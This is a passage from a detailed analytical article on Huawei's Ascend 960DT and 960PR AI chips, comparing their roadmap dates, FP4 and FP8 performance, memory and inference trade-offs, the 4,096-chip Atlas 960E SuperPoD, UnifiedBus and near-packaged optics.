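Huawei's descriptions of the 950 show how loosely it uses such terms. According to DoNews, SuperPoDs with the 950 were already in commercial use at scale, but Xu said on the same day that those with the 950DT were under test. The two statements are compatible only if "at scale" covers early installations. The thousand-odd SuperPoDs that Huawei counts as deployed contain the older 910C. Xu also admitted that not much of the 950PR was available six months after its launch. A similar delay would leave the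 960DT scarce until at least the autumn of 2027, close to its original launch date, though a chip launched then would presumably have been scarce at first too.

The change of wording may also account for part of the nine months. According to 腾讯科技, Huawei said in 2025 that it would bring out (推出) the 960 series in the fourth quarter of 2027. If "bring out" means put on sale and "ready" refers to a stage a few months earlier, the two dates mark different events. The SuperPoD dates at least partly avoid this problem because they refer to sales. The air-cooled version is due to go on sale two quarters earlier than first planned, and the liquid-cooled version one quarter earlier. This comparison is still imperfect because the SuperPoD first planned was to hold 15,488 chips, while the new one holds at most 4,096.

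### Where the chip figures come from

The only specification DoNews gives for either chip is that performance doubles. News reports from the same week give speeds, memory sizes and bandwidths to two digits. By December, Violante was treating these figures as rumours of doubtful reliability.

李's report, published on the first day of the conference, attributes the 960DT's figures to Wang's presentation: 2 PFLOPS in FP8, 4 PFLOPS in FP4 and up to 288 GB of HBM at 9.6 TB/s. It also gives 8 PFLOPS in FP4 for the 960PR and includes pictures from the event. Huawei therefore presented these figures itself, very probably on slides. The 960DT's figures match those analysts listed for the 960 in 2025, so Huawei has changed the date but kept the same target specifications.

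Huawei's written account, which partly supports these figures, lists 4,096 chips, up to 8 EFLOPS in FP8 and up to 1 PB of HBM for the new SuperPoD. That is about 1.95 PFLOPS and 244 GB per chip, which is consistent with 2 PFLOPS and 288 GB if Huawei rounded both totals down. At 192 GB per chip, the capacity reported for the 960PR, the total would be only 0.79 PB. The account has no totals for FP4 speed or memory bandwidth, so those figures come only from the presentation.

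The remaining numbers come through more intermediate sources. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026), a Russian article published the day after the keynote, lists the 960PR's memory and full specifications for the 970 and 980. It cites The Register and credits its pictures to Wccftech. The numbers probably come from a roadmap slide shown in the keynote, because the list has the same columns as the 2025 roadmap and the speeds double from the 970 to the 980, as Wang said they would. But neither 李 nor Huawei's written account gives numbers for the 970 or the 980. On the day of the keynote, Peddie (2026) said in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that some of the numbers still needed a datasheet.

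All of these are targets for products Huawei has not yet sold, and the first Ascend 950 chips fell short of their own targets.

### The 970 and the 980

Wang also extended the roadmap by a year, adding a new chip, the 980, for 2029. The 970 is still due in 2028, but ServerNews lists considerably different specifications for it than before.

| | 970, plan of 2025 | 970, plan of 2026 | 980, plan of 2026 |
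|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Q4 2028 | 2028 | 2029 |
| FP8 | 4 PFLOPS | 3.6 PFLOPS | 7.2 PFLOPS |
| FP4 | 8 PFLOPS | 14 PFLOPS | 28 PFLOPS |
| Memory | 288 GB | 288 GB | 384 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 14.4 TB/s | 14.4 TB/s | 38.4 TB/s |
| Link bandwidth | 4 TB/s | 4.4 TB/s | 8 TB/s |

The 970 is now a tenth slower in FP8 than first planned and three quarters faster in FP4. In the first plan, every chip from the 950 on was twice as fast in FP4 as in FP8. The ratio is now exactly four to one on the 960PR and nearly four to one on the 970 and the 980, and only the 960DT remains at two to one.

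The benefit to customers depends on the number format. In the earlier example, a 4,000-token prompt to a model with 80 billion weights needs about 640 trillion operations in prefill. At peak speed, the revised 970 would take 0.18 seconds in FP8, slightly longer than the 0.16 seconds of the first plan, but 0.05 seconds instead of 0.08 in FP4. Training in FP8 would therefore be slightly slower, while prefill would be much faster for operators who can run their models at 4 bits without spoiling the answers. Decode speed for a single user would not change, because the memory bandwidth is the same.

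The 980, by contrast, has 2.7 times the memory bandwidth of the 970 but only twice the computing speed. With FP8 weights, the limit for a single user of the same model would rise from 180 to 480 tokens per second.

Huawei says that computing power will keep doubling with each generation. The 970 falls slightly short in FP8, at 1.8 times the 960, and its memory is no larger than the 960DT's. Two doublings from the 960DT to the 980 would multiply speed by four, but FP8 speed rises by a factor of 3.6 and FP4 speed by a factor of seven. Most of the extra growth in FP4 comes from a change in the ratio of FP4 to FP8 speed, which Huawei cannot repeat with every chip.

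The earlier date for the 960DT has also made the intervals between generations uneven. Huawei first planned the 950DT, the 960 and the 970 for the last quarters of 2026, 2027 and 2028. The 960DT is now due one quarter after the date planned for the 950DT, and if the 970 keeps its original date, it will follow seven quarters later. Huawei still describes this as one generation a year, which is accurate by calendar year. It hasn't said whether the 970 will also move up, or whether it will split into PR and DT versions, as the 960 did after a year on the roadmap as a single chip.

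### Why the date moved

Huawei says it changed the dates because development went faster than expected, but it does not say whether the time was saved in the design, the manufacturing process, the packaging or the memory.

Some Chinese coverage credits the "Tau Scaling Law", Huawei's name for a programme to make chips faster by shortening signal travel time instead of shrinking transistors. (Tau is the usual symbol for a time constant.) LiveNews.co.nz's *Huawei Highlights Continuous Innovation, Securing Competitive Edge Through Technological Breakthroughs* (2026), another Huawei release, describes the programme's first product, a technique called LogicFolding, which stacks layers of logic and joins them with dense vertical connections to shorten the longest signal paths. He Tingbo, who heads Huawei's semiconductor business, presented the technique in May 2026, and Huawei used it in the Kirin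 9050 Pro, a smartphone chip.

Li writes that the early date would have been impossible without the Tau law, but does not attribute that claim to Wang. In the account DoNews carried, the law appears only in connection with the 970 and 980. Huawei may have used LogicFolding in the 960 without announcing it. It would be an attractive way to fit more logic into a package when the manufacturing process cannot make transistors much smaller. But stacked logic is hard to cool, and a data-center processor gives off far more heat than a phone chip. The 960DT's targets also date from eight months before He's presentation, so they don't indicate a late change in the technology.

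Other explanations concern Huawei's motives. 腾讯科技 infers that the company wants customers to start evaluating the next generation sooner. This is plausible, because moving a large model to a new chip takes months of software work, and customers with early 960DTs could do that work while supply is still limited. It would also fit a "ready" date well before volume sales. Violante points to demand from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek. That demand gave Huawei another reason to hurry and to build something stronger than the 950DT, but it doesn't explain how the company saved nine months.

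Two simpler explanations are possible, though both are conjecture. Huawei may have allowed itself plenty of extra time in 2025, when it published dates three years ahead for chips that its suppliers had never made. Splitting the 960 in two may also have helped, because the 960DT could go ahead on the original specification while engineers worked on the faster FP4 units of the 960PR. That would explain why the DT version comes first this time, after the PR version led in the 950 series.

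The early announcement is unlikely to hurt Huawei's sales at present, even if some customers put off buying the current chip to wait for the next. Xu told the journalists that the company could not make enough Ascends to meet demand in China alone.

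## What the 960DT and 960PR are designed to do

The two 960 chips differ in both computing speed and memory, while the two versions of the 950 have the same computing speed and differ mainly in memory. The table compares Huawei's targets for the 960, as ServerNews lists them, with the figures Huawei announced for the 950. The last row shows peak FP4 speed divided by memory bandwidth.

| | 950PR | 950DT | 960DT | 960PR |
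|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned date | Q1 2026 | Q4 2026 | Q1 2027 | Q3 2027 |
| Memory | 128 GB | 144 GB | 288 GB | 192 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6 TB/s | 4 TB/s | 9.6 TB/s | 2.4 TB/s |
| FP8 | 1 PFLOPS | 1 PFLOPS | 2 PFLOPS | 2 PFLOPS |
| FP4 | 2 PFLOPS | 2 PFLOPS | 4 PFLOPS | 8 PFLOPS |
| Link bandwidth | 2 TB/s | 2 TB/s | 2.2 TB/s | 2.2 TB/s |
| FP4 operations per byte | 1,250 | 500 | 417 | 3,333 |

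The 950PR can do 2.5 times as much FP4 arithmetic per byte of memory traffic as the 950DT, and the 960PR can do eight times as much as the 960DT.

Other Huawei figures support the 960DT column. In an English press release, Huawei (2026) rated a SuperPoD of 4,096 chips at 16 EFLOPS in FP4, or 3.9 PFLOPS per chip. A server blade with eight 960s provides 32 PFLOPS in FP4 and 17.9 TB/s of link bandwidth, or 4 PFLOPS and 2.2 TB/s per chip, according to 智东西's *通信墙不破，AI Agent算力不立！华为超节点“黑科技”详解* (2026). Neither FP4 total matches the 960PR's 8 PFLOPS per chip, a figure that comes only from the September presentation.

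Huawei could apparently build the 960PR with the cheap memory it already buys, though this is only an inference from the capacity and bandwidth figures. The 960PR has 1.5 times the capacity and bandwidth of the 950PR, and the Atlas 350, with 112 GB at 1.4 TB/s, has the same ratio of capacity to bandwidth. All three specifications would be consistent with 16 GB memory modules that deliver 0.2 TB/s each, with seven on the Atlas 350, eight on the full 950PR and twelve on the 960PR. The 960DT needs faster memory than the 950DT, because its bandwidth rises by a factor of 2.4 while its capacity only doubles. ServerNews cites online sources who expect it to use a version of HiZQ, Huawei's own HBM.

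### How FP4 can run four times as fast as FP8

In 2025 Huawei planned 4 PFLOPS in FP4 for the 960. The 960DT keeps that target and the 960PR doubles it, while both stay at 2 PFLOPS in FP8.

A matrix unit multiplies two small blocks of numbers at a time. It usually runs twice as fast in FP4 as in FP8 because its wires can bring in only so many bits per step, and an FP4 number has half as many bits. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (Taghian, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic element of an Ascend matrix unit as having a 256-bit input, enough for 32 numbers in FP8 or 64 in FP4.

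A factor of four takes more than that. One way is to use larger blocks in FP4, so that the unit uses each number in more multiplications. Suppose that in FP8 it multiplies a 16 × 32 block of numbers by a 32 × 16 block. It takes in 1,024 numbers, or 8,192 bits, and performs 16 × 32 × 16 = 8,192 multiplications. In FP4, the same 8,192 bits hold 2,048 numbers, enough for two 32 × 32 blocks. Their product takes 32 × 32 × 32 = 32,768 multiplications, four times as many. The unit needs no extra input wires, but it needs four times as many multipliers and must keep 1,024 running totals instead of 256.

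Extra FP4 multipliers take up fairly little chip area because a multiplier shrinks quickly as precision falls. Its core is a grid with one cell for each pairing of a binary digit from one number with a binary digit from the other. An FP8 number has four significant digits, including an implied leading 1, so its multiplier needs 16 cells. An MXFP4 or NVFP4 number has two, so its multiplier needs 4 cells, and four such multipliers take up about as much of the grid as one for FP8. HiF4 has three significant digits and needs 9 cells. This count is rough because it leaves out the adders and scaling circuits, and because the multipliers for both HiF4 and NVFP4 in the example design by Luo and colleagues take wider inputs to save work elsewhere.

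Huawei has not explained how the 960PR reaches its ratio of FP4 to FP8 performance. Unlike the two 950s, the two 960s probably use different compute dies, because chips with the same die would normally have the same ratio. Huawei could switch off half the FP4 units in the 960DT, but it would have little reason to. A separate die would help explain why the 960PR comes two quarters after the 960DT.

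It is also unclear which 4-bit format the 960PR's 8 PFLOPS refers to. ServerNews lists both MXFP4 and HiF4 among the formats the 960DT supports, but gives the 960PR's speed only as FP4. MXFP4 is easier to speed up because its scales are powers of two and, as Taghian and colleagues point out, need no floating-point multiplier. If the 960PR reaches 8 PFLOPS only in MXFP4, customers will have to use the less accurate of the two formats to get that speed.

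Much of the work in an AI data center gains nothing from faster FP4, and the vector units don't speed up either. A model that runs in FP8 or BF16 doesn't use the FP4 units. Neither does a model that only stores its weights in 4 bits, because the chip converts them back to a longer format before multiplying, though such a model still takes up less memory and decodes faster. Luo and colleagues write that developers use MXFP4 only to store weights, as OpenAI did for its open-weight gpt-oss models, because accuracy falls too far when the activations are in MXFP4 as well.

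Even a model that computes in FP4 would run less than twice as fast on the 960PR as on the 960DT, because only part of its computation uses FP4. In the two dense models that Taghian and colleagues trained (dense models use all their weights for every token), 77% to 80% of the computation ran in simulated FP4. Suppose a job has 10^16 operations, 80% in FP4 and the rest in BF16, and BF16 runs at 1 PFLOPS on both chips, about half the FP8 speed, as on the 950. The job would take 4 seconds on the 960DT (2 for FP4 and 2 for BF16) and 3 seconds on the 960PR (1 for FP4 and 2 for BF16), so the 960PR's output would be a third higher.

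### One prompt on each chip

To see what the two designs are good at, suppose a user sends a 10,000-token prompt to a dense model with 70 billion weights, and one chip does all the work at its peak speed.

For a model with 70 billion weights and a 10,000-token prompt, prefill takes one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token, or 2 × 70 billion × 10,000 = 1.4 × 10^15 operations. A decode step for a single user has to read every weight once, which is 35 GB at 4 bits per weight or 70 GB at 8 bits.

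| | 960DT | 960PR |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill in FP4 | 0.35 s | 0.18 s |
| Prefill in FP8 | 0.70 s | 0.70 s |
| One decode step, 4-bit weights | 3.6 ms | 15 ms |
| One decode step, 8-bit weights | 7.3 ms | 29 ms |

In FP4, the 960PR produces the first token in half the time the 960DT takes, but the 960DT then generates about 270 tokens per second, compared with 70 for the 960PR. The 960DT catches up after 16 tokens. It would finish a 500-token answer in about 2.2 seconds, while the 960PR would take 7.5. In FP8, the 960PR has no advantage in producing either the first token or the rest of the answer.

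These times are lower limits, since no real workload keeps a chip at its peak. HiF4 needs 4.5 bits per weight, which raises the decode step times to 4.1 and 16 milliseconds. Three other simplifications affect the comparison.

The largest is attention, the part of the model that relates each token to all the earlier ones. The computation it requires grows with the square of the prompt's length. For a model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192, as in Meta's 70-billion-weight Llama models, attention adds about 1.3 × 10^14 operations to the 10,000-token prefill, or 9%. At 100,000 tokens it adds 1.3 × 10^16, almost as much as all the work with the weights. If the operator runs attention in BF16 to protect accuracy, again at 1 PFLOPS, attention takes 13 seconds on either chip. Total prefill then takes 16.6 seconds on the 960DT and 14.9 on the 960PR, so the 960PR's advantage nearly disappears on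 the long prompts where it is supposed to matter.

Huawei's customers therefore have good reason to run attention in 4 bits too. *HiFA4* (2026) presents a way to do this on Ascend chips. The method performs both of attention's large matrix multiplications in HiF4 and keeps the softmax, the step between them that turns raw scores into proportions, in FP16. At peak speed, the 100,000-token prefill would then take 6.8 seconds on the 960DT and 3.4 on the 960PR. But the vector units would still have to compute about 26 trillion exponentials for the softmax, which faster FP4 doesn't speed up. Models with kinds of attention that need less computation, such as the delta-rule designs common in recent Chinese models, avoid much of this problem.

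The example also assumes a dense model, while many of the largest models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their blocks of weights, called experts. Qwen3-MoE-30B, for example, uses 8 of 128 experts for each token, so each expert processes one token in sixteen on average. To do 3,333 operations for every byte of 4-bit weights it reads, the 960PR must put about 830 tokens through each expert, so it must process more than 13,000 tokens together. The 960DT must process about 1,700 together. An operator could combine several users' prompts to supply enough tokens for the 960PR, but each user might wait longer.

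Operators would decode for many users at once. With 8 key-value heads per layer, as in the larger Llama models, and one byte per value, each 10,000-token conversation has a KV cache of about 1.6 GB. After storing the 4-bit weights, a 960DT has room for about 150 such conversations. Each decode step then reads about 281 GB, takes 29 milliseconds and produces 150 tokens, or 5,100 tokens per second in all. A 960PR has room for about 95 conversations and produces 1,200 tokens per second. Its arithmetic units would be busy for only about 2 of the 79 milliseconds in each step, and larger batches can't keep them busier because the memory is already full.

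### Splitting the work between PR and DT chips

At the September conference, Yang Chaobin, head of Huawei's business group for network and computing equipment, argued for running prefill and decode on different hardware, 智东西 reports. Yang added that decode could be split further because attention and the feed-forward layers, which hold most of the weights, also place different demands on hardware.

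The service first checks whether it already has a KV cache for the opening part of the prompt, such as one from an earlier turn of the conversation. A 960PR then processes the remaining tokens, producing the first token of the answer and a complete cache. The cache moves to a 960DT, which has its own copy of the weights, adds the conversation to its batch and generates the rest of the answer. Afterwards, the service can move the cache to cheaper memory or solid-state drives in case the user continues the conversation.

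Moving the 1.6 GB cache takes about 1.5 milliseconds, less than a hundredth of the time prefill takes. The 2.2 TB/s of link bandwidth counts both directions, so a chip can send at most 1.1 TB/s. Even over an ordinary 400-gigabit network port, the transfer would take only 33 milliseconds. The 960PR can also send each layer's part of the cache while it works on the next layer.

The split mainly increases the number of users a given set of chips can serve. A single user would see little difference, getting a 500-token answer in about 2.0 seconds instead of 2.2. In the FP4 example, a 960DT that only decodes can finish about 10 answers of 500 tokens per second, and a 960PR can prefill nearly 6 prompts per second. Five 960DTs and nine 960PRs would therefore handle about 51 requests per second. Without the split, the same load would take 23 960DTs, since each would spend most of its time on prefill.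 The operator would save nine chips and, more importantly for Huawei, 18 chips' worth of scarce HBM.

In FP8 the two chips prefill at the same speed, so splitting the work between them doesn't reduce the number of chips needed. The example would need about seven chips either way for each chip's worth of decoding. Splitting would still save HBM, because six of the seven could be 960PRs.

Separate chips would also give users smoother output, because when one chip does both jobs, each new prompt interrupts the answers in progress. A 0.35-second prefill on a 960DT would hold up the other 150 users for as long as it takes to write 12 tokens each. Engineers can reduce these pauses by processing the prompt in small pieces, but the prompt then takes longer.

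The number of 960PRs a service needs depends heavily on how often it can reuse old caches. Yang said that systems must spread these caches across HBM, ordinary memory and solid-state drives, and expects the caches to reach petabytes. A node of Huawei's new OceanStor M900, a storage system for this purpose, can deliver 480 GB per second. At that rate, it could return the 1.6 GB cache in under 4 milliseconds, while a 960PR would take 175 milliseconds to recompute it.

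Figures from a large service running on the 950 suggest that reuse matters a great deal. On 1 December 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). DeepSeek also published figures for two hours of real traffic, in which prompts averaged about 98,000 tokens and the median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, according to Faisal's *DeepSeek Open-Sources Production Inference Code for Huawei's Ascend 950* (2026). With the 70-billion-weight model, a 960PR at full speed would take 1.7 seconds to process a prompt of that length, even without counting attention.

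DeepSeek achieved this on older chips, and cached prompts probably explain much of the difference. An agent working through a long task resends nearly the same text at every step, so only the newest part needs prefill. The model may also use only a fraction of its weights for each token, as DeepSeek's V3.1 does, and several chips can split the work on one prompt. A few very long prompts may also have raised the average well above the typical length. Judging by prompt length alone can therefore greatly overstate the demand for a prefill chip. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028 or even 2027, so its choices will matter for Huawei.

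### Why training needs the 960DT

Most training runs use BF16 or FP8, so the 960PR's extra FP4 speed doesn't help them. Both chips reach 2 PFLOPS in FP8 and have the same link bandwidth, so the 960DT's advantage in training comes entirely from its memory.

Training needs far more memory than inference. A common method stores 16 bytes per weight: 2 for the weight in BF16, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, and 8 for two running averages that the optimizer uses to decide how much to change it. For 70 billion weights, that is 1.12 TB, which fills four 960DTs or six 960PRs before the chips store any intermediate results. At the end of each training step, the optimizer goes through nearly all of this data and does only a few operations on each number. A 960DT takes 30 milliseconds to read its full memory once, and a 960PR takes 80.

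Both chips would run the large matrix multiplications of a dense model equally fast, but the 960PR can be slower at those of a mixture-of-experts model. Suppose a chip processes 4,096 tokens with 8 of 128 experts active per token, so that each expert receives 256 tokens. In FP8, that allows about 512 operations per byte of weights. The 960DT needs 208 to run at full speed, but the 960PR needs 833, so it would reach at most about 61% of its peak. Larger batches would help, but they need more memory for intermediate results, and the 960PR has less memory than the 960DT.

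A 960PR could still train a model, and it might handle small fine-tuning jobs well enough. For a large training run, customers would be paying for FP4 units they don't use, and the chip's memory would slow the work more than the 960DT's would.

### What recommendation systems need

Newer, generative recommendation systems treat a user's past clicks and purchases much like a prompt. Their output is short, often a few items or scores, so there is little decoding. Scoring a history of 2,000 events with a billion-weight model takes 4 × 10^12 operations, or 2 milliseconds on a 960PR in FP8 and 0.5 milliseconds in FP4. A shopping or video service must do this quickly for huge numbers of users.

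The system must also look up an entry for each event. This takes little bandwidth, since 2,000 entries at 128 bytes each come to only 256 kilobytes. The difficulty is capacity, because a table of 10 billion entries takes up 1.28 TB, nearly seven times the memory of a 960PR, and would have to sit in the shared memory pool that Huawei proposes. Converge Digest reported in 2025 that Huawei was developing SuperPoDs for generative recommendation that combine Ascend chips with Kunpeng chips, its general-purpose processors. One cabinet of the newest Kunpeng system supports 192 TB of memory, according to 智东西. Huawei says UnifiedBus has cut the round trip between machines from 7 microseconds to 2. If the chip requests all 2,000 entries together, this delay is negligible compared with the computing time.

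Older recommendation systems would leave most of the 960PR's computing power unused because they do little arithmetic for each entry they look up. It is unclear whether generative recommendation systems would rank items as accurately in FP4 as in higher-precision formats, since the studies of 4-bit formats in the next part are all about language models.

### How well FP4 works in practice

The case for the 960PR over the 960DT depends on models giving good answers when both weights and activations are in FP4. To test this on large models, Luo and colleagues converted DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion weights) and LongCat (560 billion) to FP4 and ran both on ten benchmarks. They also tested four models with 7 to 14 billion weights on eight benchmarks. The table gives average scores. The NVFP4 scores are for the full version of the format, which includes an overall scale for each array.

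| Model | BF16 | NVFP4 | HiF4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four small models | 73.0 | 71.4 | 71.9 |
| LongCat | 81.3 | 77.8 | 81.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 85.4 | 85.2 | 86.4 |

HiF4 can't have made the two large models better, so their small gains over BF16 are presumably noise, and differences of about a point mean little. NVFP4's loss on LongCat is too large to be noise. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, LongCat's score fell from 59 to 39 in NVFP4 but only to 58 in HiF4. HiF4 also covers a much wider range of magnitudes without an overall scale. When Luo and colleagues left out NVFP4's overall scale, Mistral-7B dropped to near-random guessing, while HiF4 didn't need one.

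These results are encouraging for prefill in HiF4, but they come from the format's designers, and most of the benchmarks use short questions. Huawei intends the 960PR for long documents and agents, where an error in prefill goes into the KV cache and can affect every later token. Luo and colleagues also simulated HiF4 on other hardware by rounding numbers to values it can represent and multiplying them in a longer format, which shows the effect on accuracy but not on speed.

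Training is harder because the gradients contain many tiny values and a few large ones, and rounding errors build up from step to step. Taghian and other Huawei researchers trained three models on 50 billion tokens each, with nearly all the linear layers in simulated FP4. They measured how much higher the final loss (the model's average error in predicting the next token) was than when the same model was trained in BF16.

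| Model | MXFP4 | NVFP4 | HiF4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenPangu-1B | 1.75% | 1.26% | 1.25% |
| Llama3-8B | 1.44% | 0.99% | 0.85% |
| Qwen3-MoE-30B | 1.55% | 0.99% | 0.88% |

HiF4 and NVFP4 perform almost equally here, and Taghian and colleagues say the gap is too small to distinguish from chance. They put more weight on how many extra techniques each format needed. HiF4 did best with just one, a transform that spreads outliers across neighbouring values before rounding. MXFP4 and NVFP4 each needed three, and NVFP4 training failed without its overall scale. Each technique adds work at higher precision, so a format that needs fewer should keep more of FP4's speed. However, the comparison put NVFP4 at a disadvantage, because Nvidia's own recipe leaves about 15% of the linear layers in a longer format.

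Fifty billion tokens is also a short run, since developers train large models on trillions. Nvidia's researchers have seen instability appear late in much longer runs, and Taghian and colleagues accept that their figures probably understate the loss in a full-length run. A developer planning a months-long run would want stronger evidence, so FP8 or BF16 is the safer choice on the 960DT for now.

Taghian and colleagues ran everything in BF16 on older Ascend chips because, they write, no Ascend chip yet supports HiF4 or MXFP4 directly. Their claim about MXFP4 conflicts with Huawei's white paper on the 950, which lists speeds for that format. Their claim about HiF4 is consistent with the roadmap, where the 960DT is the first chip due to support it, so nobody can measure HiF4's speed on real hardware until Huawei delivers one.

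## How Huawei joins 4,096 of the chips into one system

Wang launched the Atlas 960E SuperPoD, which links up to 4,096 Ascend 960s, in the same keynote. Huawei did not say which version of the chip it uses, but only the 960DT fits both Huawei's speeds for the whole system and the memory that DoNews reports. The first two columns of figures multiply each version's targets by 4,096.

| | 4,096 × 960DT | 4,096 × 960PR | Huawei's total |
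|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 | 8.2 EFLOPS | 8.2 EFLOPS | 8 EFLOPS |
| FP4 | 16.4 EFLOPS | 32.8 EFLOPS | 16 EFLOPS |
| Memory | 1.18 PB | 0.79 PB | up to 1 PB |

A full system has 56 processor cabinets and 14 switch cabinets, according to 智东西's report of Yang's talk. The switching blades in a processor cabinet can link 72 Ascends and 18 Kunpengs. At 72 per cabinet, 56 cabinets hold 4,032 Ascends, 64 fewer than the advertised 4,096, which may be the nominal size of the network. The difference is too small to change the rounded totals.

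Huawei says the system is for models of about 10 trillion weights. At 16 bytes per weight, the basic data for training one would need 160 TB, or the memory of about 560 of the 960DT chips. The 960E would have about 1 PB left for intermediate results. It could also hold the 640 TB needed for a model of 40 trillion weights, the largest size that Liao Heng, chief scientist at Huawei's chip-design arm HiSilicon, expects Chinese laboratories to aim for in the next two years.

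Huawei describes the 960E as fully liquid-cooled, so it is presumably the SuperPoD due in the third quarter of 2027. The air-cooled version is due a quarter earlier, but Huawei hasn't said how many chips it will hold. An Atlas 960 system with the new optical links was already in testing in September 2026, according to 第一财经's *华为最新发布：让百万处理器成为一台计算机* (2026).

### What happened to the 15,488-chip plan

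The 960E is much smaller than the Atlas 960 SuperPoD that Huawei announced in September 2025. Its capability is closer to that of the full-size Atlas 950 SuperPoD. Techzine's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperPoD for AI infrastructure* is the source for the 950's cabinet count and total speed. In the table, the FP8 figure for the 2025 Atlas 960 plan and the link bandwidths for the other two systems were calculated by multiplying the per-chip figures by the number of chips.

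| | Atlas 950 SuperPoD | Atlas 960 SuperPoD, plan of 2025 | Atlas 960E SuperPoD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum chips | 8,192 | 15,488 | 4,096 |
| FP8 | 8 EFLOPS | 31 EFLOPS | 8 EFLOPS |
| Memory | over 1 PB | 4.46 PB | up to 1 PB |
| Total link bandwidth | 16 PB/s | 34 PB/s | 9 PB/s |
| Cabinets | 160 | – | 70 |

Huawei has neither withdrawn the larger system nor given it a new date. Yang called the 4,096-chip pod the basic unit for building clusters, and said better optics and switches had increased pod size from 1,024 chips to 4,096. That suggests the 8,192-chip design was still mostly a plan in September 2026, and a 15,488-chip pod would be a far bigger step.

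The switches, though, seem to be the ones the 2025 plan needed. Yang's switch has 176 ports. In a two-tier network, each first-tier switch uses half its ports for processors and half for links to the second tier, so it serves 88 processors. Each second-tier switch can connect to 176 first-tier switches, so the largest such network has 176 × 88 = 15,488 endpoints, the same number as in the 2025 plan. Huawei could probably still build the larger pod on this hardware, but for 2027 a customer should count on 4,096 chips.

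### One protocol from the chip to the cluster

UnifiedBus is supposed to make these chips behave like one computer. In a conventional cluster, a processor can directly read only the memory inside its own server. If the data it needs is in another server, that server has to pack the data into messages, convert them from its internal protocol (usually PCIe) to a network protocol, and send them to the processor's server, which unpacks and converts them again. A host processor usually directs this work and can become a bottleneck as the cluster grows.

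With UnifiedBus, all the memory in the pod shares one set of addresses. To read from another device's memory, the 960DT issues an ordinary read instruction with an address that identifies the device. The switches forward the request, and the data comes back in the same protocol. Processors, memory, storage and network cards are all peers, so any of them can start a transfer without going through a host. Yang said that this one protocol replaces more than ten. It also saves time when data leaves the pod. Liao told journalists that passing a packet from the pod's network to the cluster's takes about 150 nanoseconds, while converting between two protocols takes at least a microsecond, according to 界面新闻's *华为徐直军：昇腾中国市场份额已超英伟达* (2026).

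Neither of Huawei's figures for the delay can apply to its longest links. *Many Processors, Still One Computer* (Liao, 2026) puts a round trip at around 100 nanoseconds, while Yang's figure for the pod is 2 microseconds. Light travels about 20 centimetres per nanosecond in glass fibre, so in 100 nanoseconds it can reach a chip 10 metres away and return, if the switches add no delay. Liao's figure can therefore apply only to nearby chips. Yang also said that the links can run for more than 200 metres. Light alone needs about 2 microseconds to travel that distance and back, so his figure must be for shorter routes.

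Distant memory is also much slower to read than local memory, whatever the protocol. A 960DT should read its own HBM at 9.6 TB/s, but its links can carry only 1.1 TB/s into the chip, about a ninth as much. If a round trip takes 2 microseconds, the chip must always have 2.2 MB of data on request to keep those links full. That is about 17,000 requests at 128 bytes each, the smallest access on the 950. Programs can hide the delay by requesting data well in advance, but not when they must read one address to find the next.

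Epoch AI warns that "unified" does not mean "uniform". Huawei still uses different links and switches at different distances, and its current systems keep separate networks for some kinds of traffic. Customers can also connect several 960Es with RoCE, a standard way of moving data between servers over Ethernet, but this would bring back the conversion that UnifiedBus removes.

### Bringing the light close to the chip

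Copper wires lose more of a signal the faster it is and the farther it travels. Most data centers therefore use optical modules that plug into the edge of a circuit board, but the signal still has to reach them through copper on the board. Liao puts the loss on a fully electrical path at more than 20 decibels, which leaves less than a hundredth of the signal's power.

Huawei uses near-packaged optics (NPO), which moves the point where signals become light to about 5 centimetres from the chip. According to Liao, this removes 9 to 11 decibels of the loss. Co-packaged optics (CPO), the main alternative, puts the optical parts inside the chip's package and shortens the copper to about 5 millimetres. Liao says this would remove only about 3 decibels more, doubling the signal that arrives.

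Hi-ONE, the optical engine in the 960E, has 36 channels of 200 gigabits per second, according to Telecompaper's *Huawei debuts 3.2 Tbps and 7.2 Tbps near-packaged optical transceivers*. Together they carry 7.2 terabits per second, or 0.9 TB/s, each way. (Huawei's release gives "7.2 TB/s", which is eight times too high.) Ordinary modules need a processor that uses a lot of power to clean up the signal, but Hi-ONE doesn't because the signal arrives in better condition. Huawei (2026) says this cuts power use by about 66% and delay by about 90%.

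Hi-ONE also has built-in lasers. Liao said most manufacturers keep the laser outside and split its light among as many as 32 channels, so it must be 32 times as powerful, which strains every connection the light passes through. A built-in laser avoids this, but it must work near a hot processor, and Liao admitted that small temperature changes can stop optical parts from working. Huawei claims a tenfold improvement in reliability. In its release, the company calls Hi-ONE the first mass-produced engine of its kind, though Liao told journalists that mass production would begin soon.

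Huawei argues for NPO over CPO mainly on cost and repair. Xu said NPO costs nearly 40% less, and Liao's paper says more than 40%. Xu added that when an NPO engine fails, the operator doesn't have to scrap the AI chip with it, which is important to a company short of chips. *Huawei believes NPO is the optimal choice* also reports the argument that manufacturers can build NPO with existing supply chains. The cost figures are Huawei's own, but the problems with CPO are well known. *Powering the future of data centres* (2024), from the Asia-Pacific internet registry APNIC, says CPO uses less power but is difficult to cool, complicated to package and much more expensive.

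Others in the industry see NPO as a step toward CPO. *Why scale-up AI networks demand scalable optical test*, from the American chipmaker Marvell, argues that rising speeds will eventually force the optics into the package, and the optical-industry site Gazettabyte calls NPO a pragmatic way to get there. Xu's position is similar, since he called NPO the best choice for a considerable time but did not rule out CPO. Copper's losses grow with speed, so a 5-centimetre copper path will become harder to justify. For 2027, though, an engine that technicians can replace looks like the safer choice. More than 40 companies support a project at the Optical Internetworking Forum, an industry body, to standardize a faster NPO module, so Huawei may not be alone in choosing NPO.

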